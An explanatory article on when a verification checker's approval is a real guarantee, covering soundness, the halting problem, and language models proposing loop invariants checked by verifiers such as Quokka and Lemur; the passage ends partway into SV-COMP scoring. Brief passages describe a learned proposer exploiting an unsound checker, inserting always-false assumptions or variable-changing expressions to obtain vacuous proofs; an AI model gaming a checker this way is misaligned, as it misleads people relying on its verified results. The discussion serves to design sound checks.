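# Soundness of Verification Oracles: When a Checker's Approval Is a Guarantee, and What a Learned Component Can Inherit from It

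## What a checker's True, False and Unknown mean

Formal verification uses mathematical reasoning to try to prove that a program behaves as it should. A verification tool takes a program and a precise statement about it, and tries to determine whether the statement is true of every possible run, whereas testing checks only the runs that somebody tried. Verification has long been used on software whose failure would be dangerous, but it is laborious because a proof usually needs intermediate facts about the program that are hard to find. In recent years, researchers have used language models to propose these facts. The models are often wrong, so a separate procedure, called a verification oracle or checker, has to examine the proposals and reject the false ones. The value of the checker's approval depends above all on whether the checker is sound.

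A program here means a set of instructions together with the rules of its language, which fix what each instruction does. An execution is one run of the program on one input, and a property is a claim about all executions. *LEMUR* (Wu, Barrett and Narodytska, 2023), a paper on combining language models with verifiers, writes a property as a pair of a condition on the program's variables and the line at which the condition must be true. In one example, a loop starts a counter x at 0 and keeps adding 4, and the property is that x is never 30 at a certain line. A property holds if its condition is true every time any execution reaches its line. It fails if even one execution reaches the line with the condition false, and that execution, or the input that causes it, is a counterexample. A specification, which people write and can get wrong, is the property or set of properties that a program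 must have to count as correct.

### Soundness and completeness

A checker receives a program and a property and answers True, False or Unknown. *Quokka* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) defines soundness separately for the two conclusive answers. A checker is sound for True if the property holds whenever it answers True, and sound for False if the property fails whenever it answers False. "Sound" without qualification means both. Unknown makes no claim about the property, so it cannot be wrong. A checker may answer Unknown because it reached a time limit or because its methods cannot decide the property.

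| Checker's answer | The property holds | The property fails |
|---|---|---|
| True | correct proof | wrong proof |
| False | false alarm | correct refutation |
| Unknown | no claim | no claim |

A false alarm wastes an investigator's time or leads someone to throw away a good program, whereas a wrong proof puts a defective program into use with a guarantee that the defect is absent.

Soundness alone does not make a checker useful, since a checker that answers Unknown to everything is sound. A checker is complete for a class of inputs if it answers True or False on every one of them, which this checker never does. Completeness alone is not enough either, since a checker that answers True to everything is complete but wrong about every property that fails.

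Writers use terms for a checker's mistakes differently enough to mislead readers. In *Soundness and Completeness Warnings in ESC/Java2*, Kiniry, Morkan and Denby (2006) describe a tool that looks for common errors in Java programs. They call an error that the tool misses a "false positive" and a warning about an error that cannot occur a "false negative"; many other writers do the reverse. They use "incomplete" to mean that the tool gives spurious warnings.

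ESC/Java2 has no way to report Unknown. It either prints warnings about a piece of code or prints none, and users will naturally take the absence of warnings as approval. When its theorem prover runs out of time with neither a proof nor a counterexample, ESC/Java2 prints no warning, so a result that should be Unknown looks like True. The prover also sometimes stops early and reports a potential counterexample that more work would have ruled out, so an Unknown becomes a false alarm. Kiniry and his co-authors responded by adding messages that alert the user wherever the tool's reasoning may be unsound or incomplete.

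Many checkers hand the hard part of the work to a satisfiability solver, a program that looks for values of variables that make a logical formula true. The checker writes a formula for a violation, which describes the program's steps and adds that the required condition is false at the end. If the solver answers "sat", the values it found are a counterexample, and the checker answers False. If the solver answers "unsat", which sounds like a failure, no values make the formula true, so there is no violation and the checker answers True.

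However, an "unsat" covers only what the formula describes. ESC/Java2 considers only paths that complete at most one iteration of a loop, so a defect that first appears on the second pass is outside the formula, and the search finds no violation.

### One claim about Math.abs, three answers

The claim that Java's library method Math.abs never returns a negative number is false, even though it looks like part of the definition of absolute value. OpenJDK, the open-source version of Java, implements the method for the whole-number type int in a single line, which returns −a if a is less than zero and a otherwise. The result is negative for exactly one int, Integer.MIN_VALUE.

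A Java int takes up 32 bits and runs from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647, so the most negative value has no positive partner. The machine negates a number by inverting every bit and adding one. The bit pattern of −2,147,483,648 is a one followed by 31 zeros. Inverting it gives a zero followed by 31 ones, and adding one gives the original number again. CERT's *NUM00-J. Detect or prevent integer overflow*, a secure-coding rule, quotes the language specification as saying that the built-in integer operators do not indicate overflow in any way. Programmers run into this problem when they use Math.abs to turn a random number or a fingerprint into a non-negative one, and documentation in Chromium's source code warns that on rare occasions the result will be negative.

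Suppose that a checker models int as an unbounded integer. If a is zero or more, the result is a, which is not negative. If a is less than zero, the result is −a, which is positive. The solver searches for an integer that gives a negative result and returns "unsat", so the checker answers True. Each step is valid for unbounded integers, but Java's int is bounded, so the proof is wrong.

If we ask the same solver the same question about 32-bit patterns, it returns "sat" with a = −2,147,483,648, and the checker returns False along with that input. A weaker checker, with no method for arithmetic at the edge of the range or with too little time, returns Unknown. Unknown is less helpful than False, but soundness rules out only True here.

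Real tools make this simplification deliberately. KeY, a verifier for Java, has three settings for integer arithmetic as of version 2.10. The default treats int as having infinite range and, according to the documentation, does not meet the criteria for correctness. The second setting follows Java's arithmetic exactly, and the third also requires a proof that no operation overflows. Kiniry and colleagues list unlimited integers among ESC/Java2's sources of unsoundness, but explain that they simplify the checker, reduce the annotation users must write, and still let the tool catch many common errors. OpenJML, another Java verifier, is stricter by default. It follows Java's arithmetic in program code and reports an error wherever an operation might overflow, so it would flag the negation inside Math.abs.

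A practical number of random tests is unlikely to find the bad int. A uniformly random int is the bad one with probability 1 in 2³², so a thousand independent tests find it with probability about 2.3 in ten million, and an even chance of finding it takes roughly three billion tests. An experienced tester would try the extreme values first. One could also test every int, which takes a modern computer seconds, and that exhaustive run would be a sound and complete checker for this one method. The 64-bit version of Math.abs has the same defect, but testing every input would take about 585 years at a billion calls per second.

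To fix this, Java 15 added a companion method, proposed in OpenJDK's *add Math.absExact*, that throws an exception (an error signal that interrupts the program) for the most negative value. The claim "never returns a negative number" is true of absExact because the method returns nothing for that input. The claim does not cover whether an interruption suits the calling program. A method that returned 0 for every input would also satisfy the claim.

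### Why some answers must be Unknown

Given enough time, a checker can always reach True or False for Math.abs, but no checker can do this for programs in general, because of the halting problem. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can correctly determine, in finite time, for every program and input, whether the program eventually stops on that input. If some procedure H could, one could write a program D that takes the text of a program, uses H to determine whether that program stops when given its own text, then runs forever if H outputs yes and stops if H outputs no. Given its own text, D would stop if and only if it did not stop, so H cannot exist.

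A checker that always finishes and is sound for both True and False must answer Unknown on some programs, because otherwise it could solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do. For any program M and input x, we could build a new program that runs M on x and goes to a final line L however M exits. The new program reaches L exactly when M stops on x. If the checker never answered Unknown, we could ask it about the property "no execution ever reaches L", and it would answer True when M runs forever and False when M stops.

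A longer time limit will not remove the difficulty. *Why Writing Correct Software Is Hard* gives the argument in terms of Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a program. There are finitely many machines of any given size, so those that stop have a maximum running time. If a checker could compute that maximum for every size, it could run any machine for that many steps and conclude that a machine still running will never stop. This would again solve the halting problem, so no procedure can compute the maximum for every size.

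The theorem concerns programs with unlimited memory. A real computer has finitely many states, so a checker could in principle go through them all, but in practice there are far too many. Nor does the theorem imply that Unknown must be frequent. A checker can be complete for a useful class of programs, such as those without loops on fixed-width integers. Kiniry and colleagues write that some of their own tool's incompleteness is inevitable because the questions are undecidable, and that the developers accepted some to keep the tool fast and simple.

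### Confirming a False and confirming a True

A False that comes with a counterexample is usually easy to confirm. If a checker reports that Java's Math.abs can return a negative number and gives −2,147,483,648 as the input, anyone can confirm this with one call, without trusting the checker. Confirmation is harder when a failure may depend on the exact order in which parallel parts of a program run, or when the property is one like "the program eventually responds", whose counterexample is an endless run. If a checker answers False without supplying an input, the user has no counterexample to run.

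A True verdict covers every execution, so no single run can confirm it. For Math.abs, a thousand random runs would almost certainly be consistent with the wrong proof.

Better tools cannot entirely remove this imbalance. For any fixed certificate format that a sound checker can examine, some true properties of the form "no execution ever reaches L" have no certificate. A violation of such a property is a finite run, so a search through all runs will find one if it exists. If every true property of this form also had a finite certificate, we could alternate between searching for a violation and searching for a certificate, and one search would always succeed. That would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

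*Designing Programs That Check Their Work* (Blum and Kannan, 1989) proposes checking a program's output only on the input at hand, leaving its behaviour on other inputs unproved. An abstract on Grantome, a database of research grants, gives the example of graph isomorphism, the problem of whether two networks are identical up to a relabelling of their points. If a program answers yes and supplies the relabelling, anyone can confirm that it works. A no has no such simple proof, so the checker picks one of the two graphs at random, shuffles its labels, and asks the program whether the result matches the first graph. If the two graphs differ, a correct program identifies the source every time. If they are the same, the shuffled graph gives no information about which one was picked, so the program's answer is consistent with the choice only half the time. Twenty rounds reduce the chance of accepting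 a wrong no to about one in a million.

Kompella and Adleman (1991), in *Fast Checkers for Cryptography*, reproduce Blum's general definition of a checker. The checker takes an input and a confidence parameter k, queries the program, and outputs CORRECT or BUGGY. If the program is right on all inputs, the checker must output CORRECT with probability at least 1 − 1/2ᵏ. If the program's output on the given input is wrong, the checker must output BUGGY with at least that probability. If the program is right on this input but wrong elsewhere, the checker may output either. BUGGY therefore indicates a bug somewhere in the program, while CORRECT indicates only that the output on the given input is right, with an error probability the user can make as small as desired. Kompella and Adleman add that a useful checker must be much faster than solving the problem, because otherwise one could run a program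 known to be correct and compare the outputs.

When a guarantee has to cover every execution, the program's supplier can be required to prove it. Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) describes how a computer could use this approach to safely run machine code from a stranger. The recipient publishes a safety policy listing the permitted operations and the conditions for each, and the supplier sends the code with a formal proof that it obeys the policy. The recipient derives the exact statement that needs proof from the code itself, so the supplier can't attach a valid proof about some other program. The recipient then checks the proof step by step, which is quick and mechanical even though finding the proof may be slow and may need human help. Once the proof has passed, the code can run any number of times without further safety checks. Tampering with the code or the proof usually makes the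 check fail, and if the altered package still passes, the altered code is also safe.

### The proposer, the checker and the trusted base

Necula's supplier may find the proof by any means, including guesswork, and systems that pair a language model with a checker rely on the same freedom. A proposer produces a candidate, which may be a proof, a program, a plan or an intermediate fact about a program, and the checker checks it against a property. If the answer is True, the system accepts the candidate. If the answer is False or Unknown, the system discards the candidate or returns it to the proposer, perhaps with the counterexample, and the proposer tries again. Wu and colleagues treat each suggestion from their language model as an assumption until a verifier has proved it.

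In such a loop, the quality of the proposer affects whether and how soon a candidate is accepted. If the checker is sound for True, every accepted candidate has the property, however poor the proposer. (Soundness for False matters less here, since a false alarm only rejects a good candidate.) Wei and colleagues prove a theorem of this kind for a pipeline that combines two verifier answers.

If a checker is unsound, repeated attempts make it more likely to accept a false candidate. Suppose it wrongly accepts one false candidate in a thousand. After a thousand independent false candidates, the chance that it has accepted at least one is about 63 per cent. The risk may be higher with a proposer that learns from the checker's answers, because its training rewards whatever the checker accepts.

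The trusted base is everything that must be correct for an acceptance to mean what people take it to mean. Kiniry and colleagues distinguish three levels at which a verifier can be unsound: the logic in which it reasons, the translation of the program into that logic, and the theorem prover that does the reasoning. The base also includes the specification, the compiler and hardware used to run the program, and the ordinary code that passes candidates to the checker and reads the verdicts. Competitions between verifiers provide figures on how often they go wrong in practice.

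The proposer stays outside the trusted base only if the candidate format prevents it from adding assumptions that the checker accepts without proof. ESC/Java2, for example, lets users write assumptions into a program and takes them as true. A proposer with the same freedom could insert an assumption that is always false. Because no execution satisfies that assumption, the checker would find no violations after it and would report True for every later property.

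A certificate reduces what the recipient must trust. In Necula's account, the recipient must trust only the program that checks proofs and the soundness of the safety policy, not the large and complicated software that found the proof. The error can still lie in the parts that must be trusted. The two-case argument about Math.abs is short enough to write out as a formal proof, and a flawless proof checker that worked with unbounded integers would accept it. Necula's worked example leaves out the overflow behaviour of addition for simplicity, so a proof that passes under that policy does not show whether a sum has exceeded its range.

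## Loop invariants proposed by a language model and accepted by a verifier

Loops are among the hardest parts of a program to verify automatically because they may run any number of times. A verifier cannot examine each pass separately, so it needs one condition that holds for every pass. Since 2023, several research groups have built systems in which a language model proposes this condition and a verifier checks it.

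### The loop rule

An invariant is a condition that holds every time execution reaches a given point of the program. For a loop, that point is usually the start of each pass. A rule that Tony Hoare published in 1969 uses an invariant to replace a claim about any number of passes with three claims that a solver can check. Suppose that a condition Pre is true before the loop, that the loop repeats its body as long as a condition B is true, and that we want Post to be true when it stops. An invariant I proves this if it meets three conditions, which King and Koutavas (2026), in *Learning from Mutants*, call initiation, preservation and exit:

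- Initiation: Pre implies I, so I is true when the loop starts.
- Preservation: if I and B are both true and the body runs once, I is true again afterwards.
- Exit: if I is true and B is false, then Post is true.

*Not All Invariants Are Equal* (Pinto, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a loop in which x starts at 0 and y at 100. Each pass adds 3 to x and subtracts 5 from y, and the loop stops once y is zero or less. The goal is to prove that x is then greater than y, and the invariant 5x + 3y = 300 is enough to do so. It holds at the start because 5 × 0 + 3 × 100 = 300. Each pass adds 15 to 5x and subtracts 15 from 3y, so the sum stays the same. When the loop stops, y is at most zero, so 5x is at least 300, and x is at least 60 and therefore greater than y. None of these steps depends on how many passes the loop makes. The invariant rule does not show that the loop stops,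 which needs a separate argument.

Checking these conditions is mechanical once somebody has supplied I. Finding I is hard, partly because the goal itself usually cannot serve as I. For example, in a loop where x starts at 0 and grows by 4 on each pass, the goal might be that x is never 30. This goal is true on every pass, but it fails preservation because 26 satisfies "x is not 30" and one more pass would turn 26 into 30. The loop never reaches 26, but "x is not 30" does not rule it out. A condition that meets both initiation and preservation is called inductive, so "x is not 30" is an invariant but not an inductive one.

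People often find the missing information by working backwards from the failure. *Learning to Find Proofs and Theorems by Learning to Refine Search Strategies* (Laurent and Platzer, 2022) illustrates this with a loop that, while y is below 1000, adds y to x and then adds 1 to y. The goal is x ≥ y. To preserve it, a pass must end with x + y ≥ y + 1, which requires x ≥ 1. Preserving x ≥ 1 requires y ≥ 0, which every pass preserves. The three conditions together form an inductive invariant. Larger programs have many more possible additions at each step, and most don't help. The general problem is undecidable, so no algorithm solves it for every loop.

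Some verifiers, such as UAutomizer, search for invariants themselves. UAutomizer analyses C programs and is one of the strongest of these verifiers. Its invariant for the example with 5x + 3y = 300 is a list of 21 alternative ranges for x and y. Pinto and colleagues asked a language model to simplify the list, and it returned the single equation. They found that verification with the equation took about half as long.

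### Assumptions and vacuous proofs

A verifier can use a guessed invariant before anyone has proved it by treating it as an assumption. An assumption is a program statement with a condition. If the condition is false when an execution reaches the statement, the execution ends. Otherwise, it continues unchanged. An assertion instead reports an error when its condition is false.

Adding an assumption can therefore remove executions or cut them short, but it cannot create new behaviour. Suppose an execution of the program with the assumption added violates a goal. It must have satisfied the assumption each time it reached the assumption's line, or it would have ended earlier. The original program can take the same steps, so the goal fails there too, and a verifier's answer of False under the assumption also holds for the original program.

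A True under an assumption covers only the executions that the assumption lets through. If it ends every execution before the goal's line, as an always-false assumption on an earlier line does, the goal holds vacuously, meaning that no execution is left to violate it. So a True under an assumption proves nothing about the original program until somebody discharges the assumption by proving that its condition holds every time execution reaches it. (A language model that writes whole programs can create the same problem by leaving an undischarged assumption in the code.)

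### Quokka's two queries and its soundness theorem

Quokka, the system that Wei and colleagues built, discharges the assumption by asking the verifier two questions about each guess. Let p be the goal and q the candidate invariant that the language model proposes. Write V(A, p) for the verifier's answer when it has to decide whether p holds in the program with the assumptions in A added. The two queries are as follows:

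- The invariant query, V(∅, q), asks whether q is an invariant of the original program, with nothing assumed.
- The goal query, V({q}, p), asks whether p holds if q is assumed.

Quokka combines the answers with three rules. If the goal query returns False, the result is False, whatever the invariant query returns. Otherwise, the result is the goal query's answer if the invariant query returns True, and Unknown if it does not. These rules cover all nine combinations of answers, and the result is True only when both queries return True.

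| Invariant query | Goal query: True | Goal query: False | Goal query: Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | False | Unknown |
| False | Unknown | False | Unknown |
| Unknown | Unknown | False | Unknown |

The theorem of Wei and colleagues states that if the verifier is sound, then p holds whenever the result is True and fails whenever the result is False.

In the True case, the table shows that both queries returned True. Because the verifier is sound for True, the invariant query's result means that q holds whenever an execution of the original program reaches q's line, and the goal query's result means that p holds in every execution of the program with q assumed. Since q is never false at its line, the assumption never ends an execution. The two programs therefore have the same executions, so p holds in the original program.

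In the False case, the goal query must have returned False. Because the verifier is sound for False, some execution of the program with q assumed violates p. The original program can take the same steps, so it also violates p.

The argument does not depend on where q came from, so a language model can propose q without being part of the trusted base. The proof uses soundness for True on both queries but soundness for False only on the goal query.

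The invariant query is more lenient than the loop rule, since q need not be inductive. UAutomizer may prove q by any sound method, including finding its own further invariants. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, is stricter because it checks directly that the invariants written on a loop meet initiation and preservation, so the proposer must supply everything the induction needs.

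### A true goal and a false one

The loop that counts in fours shows the theorem at work, and also what happens when its premise fails. In the version that Wu and colleagues use, x is an unsigned 32-bit integer. The candidate goes at the start of the loop body, ahead of the check on x:

```
x = 0;
while (...) {
    /* candidate goes here */
    assert(x != 30);
    x = x + 4;
}
```

Suppose the model proposes x % 4 == 0, which means that x is divisible by 4. This is true when x is 0, and adding 4 preserves it, even on overflow, because x wraps around at 2³², a multiple of 4. (If the loop added 3 on each pass instead, overflow would break the invariant x % 3 == 0, but only after more than a billion passes, when x wrapped from 4,294,967,295 to 2.) The invariant query can therefore return True. The goal query can also return True, since 30 is not divisible by 4 and so cannot equal x. Quokka's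 rules then give True, which is correct.

Wu and colleagues adapted this loop from a task in SV-COMP, an annual competition for software verifiers. Nineteen of 24 tools failed to solve the task, including UAutomizer, that year's overall winner. GPT-4 consistently suggested x % 4 == 0, although the program contains no remainder operation. Many traditional tools build their conditions mainly from operators and values that appear in the program. The paper's informal explanation, that x is never divisible by 3, is wrong because x reaches 12 on the fourth pass. This error is harmless because the verifier checks the invariant without using the explanation.

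If we change the goal to x != 28, it becomes false, since x is 28 on the eighth pass. If the model proposes x % 4 == 1, the assumption fails on the first pass, where x is 0, and the execution ends before it reaches the assertion. Every execution that enters the loop ends there, so the goal holds vacuously and the goal query correctly returns True.

A sound verifier cannot return True on the invariant query, because x % 4 == 1 is false on the first pass. It returns False or Unknown, and Quokka's result is Unknown. But a wrong True on this query is enough for the rules to give True, and Quokka then certifies a false goal. The error concerns an intermediate statement that the user may never read, while the user's report is about x != 28.

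### Why a candidate must not change the program

Even a sound verifier would not help if the candidate invariant could change the program's variables. In C, `==` compares two values, while `=` assigns one. An assignment is also an expression whose value is the value assigned, and C treats any non-zero value as true.

If the model writes the assignment x = 4 instead of a comparison, Quokka would certify the false goal x != 28 from the earlier example. As an assertion, x = 4 never fails, because its value is always 4, which counts as true, so the invariant query returns True. As an assumption, it never ends an execution, but it resets x to 4 at the start of every pass. The variable then moves between 4 and 8 and never reaches 28, so the goal query also returns True. Both answers are correct for the programs the verifier received. The proof fails because it requires that adding a true assumption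 leave the executions unchanged, and x = 4 changes them.

Wei and colleagues instruct the model not to modify any variable and filter its output before it reaches the verifier. The filter rejects increments and decrements (++ and --), compound assignments such as +=, and a standalone equals sign. It allows ordinary arithmetic and logical operators. Quokka also requires the output to follow a fixed format and name a permitted line, and it leaves other malformed expressions for the C parser or the verifier to reject. A function call can also change a variable, and the filter's symbol checks would not detect it. The filter is only a few lines of ordinary code, but it belongs to the trusted base because the theorem depends on it.

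### Lemur's chains of sub-goals

Quokka stops after one guess, while Lemur, the earlier system of Wu and colleagues, can build a chain in which proving one guess requires another guess. Lemur keeps a list of goals that starts with the original one, along with at most one current assumption, and its rules specify how the list may change.

| Rule | When it applies | What Lemur does |
|---|---|---|
| Propose | The verifier answers Unknown on the current goal | Takes a condition q from the model and assumes it |
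| Decide | The verifier answers True on the current goal with q assumed | Makes q the current goal and drops the assumption |
| Repair | The goal stays Unknown with q assumed, or the verifier refutes q after q has become a goal | Asks the model for a revised q and assumes that |
| Backtrack | The verifier does not answer True on a sub-goal | Returns to the previous goal with a different assumption |
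| Success | The verifier answers True on the current goal with nothing assumed | Reports the original goal as proved |
| Fail | The verifier answers False on the original goal, with or without an assumption | Reports the original goal as refuted |

In the example with x != 30, suppose the verifier first returns Unknown and the model proposes x % 2 == 0. This is an invariant, but 30 is even, so the verifier still returns Unknown. Lemur prompts the model for a repair and receives x % 4 == 0. The verifier now proves the goal under this assumption. Lemur then makes x % 4 == 0 the current goal, and the verifier proves that too. If the model had proposed x % 4 == 1, Lemur would have made it a sub-goal in the same way, failed to prove it, and backtracked.

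The argument for soundness extends the one for Quokka. Lemur adds q to the list only after the verifier has proved the previous goal with q assumed. When the verifier proves the last goal with nothing assumed, that proof discharges the assumption used to prove the previous goal, and so on back to the original. Fail applies only to the original goal, because a false sub-goal shows that the guess was bad but leaves the original goal open.

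Lemur has one more success rule, which can use a sub-goal that is not an invariant. Suppose a program reads a setting once, before its loop, and never changes it. "The setting is on" is not an invariant, because the setting is off in some executions. But if the goal holds both when we assume the setting is on and when we assume it is off, it holds in every execution.

This is valid only if the sub-goal is stable, which means that within any single execution it is either true every time its line is reached or false every time. Its value may differ between executions. The false goal x != 28 shows why stability is needed. Let q be x % 8 == 4. At the start of successive passes x is 0, 4, 8, 12 and so on, so q alternates between false and true. If we assume q, the execution ends on the first pass. If we assume the opposite, it ends on the second. x never reaches 28 in either case, so the goal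 holds under both assumptions even though it is false. The stability condition rules out this argument because q changes within a single execution. Stability is a claim about every execution, so a tool that uses the rule also needs a sound way to establish it.

The rules alone do not ensure that Lemur finishes, because the model could keep suggesting new sub-goals forever. Wu and colleagues therefore limit the number of suggestions for each goal and require each sub-goal to be on an earlier line than the goal it supports. With these limits, the procedure always ends in success, failure or Unknown.

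### Early results

Wu and colleagues tested Lemur on Code2Inv, an existing set of 133 small C programs with one loop each. Using GPT-4, Lemur solved 107, compared with 68 for the verifier ESBMC on its own and 92 for the neural network the benchmark was created for. Lemur also solved 25 of 47 harder SV-COMP tasks, while ESBMC and UAutomizer solved one each. This second comparison favours Lemur because Wu and colleagues had picked short programs that neither verifier could solve within ten minutes. Wei and colleagues later tried Lemur on 50 randomly chosen tasks that UAutomizer had failed to solve within ten minutes. Lemur solved 12, so it still had an advantage, but a smaller one.

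King and Koutavas point out that nobody can now reproduce early invariant experiments with GPT-4, because OpenAI withdrew the model from its API in 2026. This affects the success rates more than the proofs, because anyone who has a recorded invariant can rerun the verifier on it without GPT-4.

Another early system, Loopy, prompts a model for many candidate conditions and filters them with the Houdini method. Houdini starts with all the candidates and repeatedly discards any that the checker cannot establish using the rest, until the remaining set is inductive. A true condition can therefore survive even if the model listed it among false ones. In *Finding Inductive Loop Invariants using Large Language Models* (2023), Loopy's developers assembled 469 single-loop programs whose assertions can be proved and 86 with a counterexample. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification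 Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) reports that GPT-4 found correct invariants for 50.5 per cent of the 469 with a basic prompt and up to 15 attempts. The figure rose to 84.9 per cent with hints about common patterns, reuse of candidates and feedback from the verifier.

Wei and colleagues found that UAutomizer, a conventional verifier, solved 413 of the same 469 programs on its own within ten minutes, while Loopy solved 403. Within ten seconds, UAutomizer solved 372 and Loopy none. Much of the difference comes from the underlying tools, since Loopy relies on Frama-C, which, unlike UAutomizer, does not find loop invariants by itself. The question for later systems was therefore whether a language model adds anything to an already strong verifier.

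### What Quokka adds to UAutomizer

The soundness theorem does not answer this question. It would still hold if the verifier always returned Unknown, or if the model always proposed the condition "true", which passes the invariant query but leaves the goal query as hard as the original problem. So the theorem does not guarantee a useful candidate or a conclusive answer. It also does not guarantee a speed-up, since two queries and a model call can take longer than querying the verifier directly.

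Wei and colleagues evaluated Quokka on 866 SV-COMP tasks, with programs averaging 52 lines. Quokka prompts the model for one candidate at the start of one loop, even if the program has several loops, and runs the two queries in parallel. The table shows how many candidates UAutomizer verified as invariants, and how many tasks Quokka solved that UAutomizer alone did not solve in the same time. The times include the model's running time.

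| Model | Verified invariants | Extra tasks solved at 60 seconds | Extra tasks solved at 500 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 342 | 5 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 419 | 5 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 487 | 13 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 500 | 11 | 0 |
| o3 | 550 | 17 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 620 | 16 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 689 | 17 | 1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 694 | 15 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 710 | 21 | 1 |

The best model more than doubled the weakest one's count of verified invariants, but the gain over UAutomizer was small. GPT-5.2 added 21 tasks out of 866 at 60 seconds and only one at 500. These figures understate the gain, partly because Wei and colleagues wanted to measure speed and so chose mostly tasks that UAutomizer can eventually solve, which left few unsolved at 500 seconds. The models are also all about a year old or more, so current ones would probably do better. On the 47 hard tasks from the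 Lemur experiments, where UAutomizer alone solved none within ten minutes, Quokka with GPT-5.2 solved 24 and Lemur with the same model solved 20.

Better prompting and more attempts also helped. Sampling eight candidates from GPT-5.2 for each task and keeping the one that led to the fastest proof raised the gains to 25 tasks at 60 seconds and three at 500 seconds.

Wrong guesses explain only a small part of the failures. For GPT-5.2, the verifier refuted 56 candidates, while one or both queries timed out in 490 cases. Wei and colleagues examined 50 timeouts from the three strongest models by hand. Only seven involved an incorrect invariant. In 19 the model had repeated the goal, and in four more it had nearly repeated it. Repeating the goal is harmless but useless, because the invariant query is then the same as the original problem. Nine candidates were true but trivial, and five were strong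 invariants that still timed out. In the remaining six, the goal was false and the model had proposed a correct invariant.

The verifier can also fail to confirm a candidate that a person would find obvious. In one program, the variables c and y both start at zero and grow by one on each pass. The model proposed c == y, but UAutomizer could not confirm it within the time limit, so the result was Unknown. This is consistent with the theorem but does not help the user.

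### Nine false goals in a standard benchmark

A test set that contains only true goals can show how often a system succeeds, but not whether it would accept a false goal. Code2Inv appears to contain some false goals by accident. In *CLN2INV*, Ryan, Wong and colleagues (2019) removed nine of its 133 programs because some permitted inputs violate the goal. Their system solved the remaining 124. *Learning Nonlinear Loop Invariants with Gated Continuous Logic Networks (Extended Version)* (2020) also excluded nine programs as theoretically unsolvable.

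No condition can meet initiation, preservation and exit for such a program, because the loop rule would then prove a false statement. Yet Bharti, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Loop Invariant Generation*, report solving all 133 programs. They used three OpenAI reasoning models and the solver Z3, which returned counterexamples for the models to use in the next attempt. One model, o1, solved every program on its first attempt. Laurent and Platzer, who used no language model, also report solving every program in a 132-program version.

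These results cannot all be right if the groups tested the same programs. They may have used different versions of the benchmark or translated the programs into logic differently, or a check may have accepted something false. The published accounts do not show which of these happened.

The solver script printed in the paper by Bharti and colleagues has a fault that would make it accept inadequate invariants. It adds the negations of all three loop conditions to one formula and asks once whether the formula is satisfiable. The answer is "unsat" if even one of the conditions always holds, because its negation is then impossible. The script would therefore accept the candidate "true" for any goal, since "true" always meets initiation. Elsewhere, the paper describes checking each condition separately and gives an example in which Z3 finds a violation of the exit condition alone, which the printed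 script could not have produced. The actual program therefore probably did not have this fault, but a system that used this script would certify false goals even with a sound solver.

### Feedback to the proposer

Most of Quokka's failures came from candidates that proved too little or took too long to check, so recent work has tried to improve the candidates. The acceptance check can stay unchanged, so wrong feedback can only waste an attempt.

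In *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) look for mistakes in the model's reasoning. When a candidate invariant fails, their tool Loris prompts the model to write a proof of the condition that failed. A model then translates each step into a logical implication, and a solver checks whether it is valid.

In one of their examples, a counter j runs from 1 to m, and each pass adds or subtracts 1 from a variable a that starts at zero. The goal is that a ends between −m and m. The model proposed correct bounds on a in terms of j but left out the upper limit on j. When the researchers told it only that its invariants were correct but insufficient, it replaced the bounds on a with the goal. The goal fails preservation because a pass that starts with a equal to m can raise a to m + 1.

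Loris asked for a proof instead. The model wrote that j must equal m + 1 when the loop ends, but the exit condition, j > m, does not imply this on its own. Loris reported that step as the error, and the model added the missing condition that j is at most m + 1. Verification then succeeded.

With GPT-4.1, Loris solved 445 of 460 programs in at least one of five runs. Two earlier systems solved 414 and 409 with the same model. Feedback accounts for much of this, since 41 per cent of the successful runs with GPT-4.1 needed at least one round of it, as did 66 per cent with the reasoning model o4-mini. Feedback works less well when the model has misinterpreted the whole program. In one failure, the model kept adjusting its invariants to allow for a branch of the loop that could never run.

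The translation into logic is imperfect; Li and colleagues checked 108 translated steps by hand and found 90 correct. A mistranslated step can make the model try to fix an error that does not exist, but Frama-C still has to prove all three loop conditions for the final candidate. Frama-C checks each condition while assuming the others hold. Proof of a single condition therefore has the same status as a True under an undischarged assumption, and Loris accepts a candidate only when every condition passes.

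Feedback can also come during training. Wei and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on invariants that UAutomizer had produced, and the number of verified invariants rose only from 419 to 431. Pinto and colleagues blame the quality of the training data, since the verifier's invariants are often as unwieldy as the list of 21 ranges. They had a language model rewrite such invariants more simply and kept the versions that the verifier confirmed as correct and useful. Training on these versions nearly doubled the rate of correct invariants for two small Qwen3 models. A larger one, with 14 billion parameters, matched GPT-5.2 on total verification time.

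King and Koutavas train models on invariants that fail verification. They take Dafny programs with working invariants and damage the invariants in one of 26 ways, such as deleting a clause, changing "less than" to "less than or equal to", or copying a clause from another loop. If Dafny reports an error, they keep the damaged invariant, the error message and the original as a training example. They discard the damaged invariant if the program still verifies or Dafny runs out of time. Many of the damaged invariants are true but too weak, which is also a common fault in a model's real guesses.

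Gemma-4-E4B, a model small enough to run on consumer hardware, verified 8.1 per cent of 472 Dafny test programs before training and 50.8 per cent afterwards, without using feedback during the test. Qwen3.5-4B improved from 9.3 to 53.6 per cent. Training worked better with invariants damaged in several ways at once than with invariants damaged in only one way.

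## How often program verifiers give wrong answers in competition

The soundness results for Quokka and Lemur assume a sound verifier. The largest public test of this assumption is the annual SV-COMP competition, where the organisers compare each answer with the expected one. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* (Beyer and Strejček, 2026) describes the 2026 edition, which ran 61 verifiers on C programs and 11 on Java programs.

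### Tasks and scores

A task consists of a program, a property and the expected answer. The 36,402 C tasks cover six properties: the program never calls a designated error function, uses memory safely, frees all its memory before it ends, never overflows a signed integer, has no data races (conflicting accesses to the same memory by parallel threads), and always terminates. For each task, a verifier gets 15 minutes of processor time, 15 GB of memory and four processing units. It answers True or False and must usually supply a witness, SV-COMP's word for a certificate.

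A verifier earns 2 points for a correct True and 1 for a correct False. It loses 16 points for a false alarm and 32 for a wrong proof, and scores zero if it reaches no conclusion.

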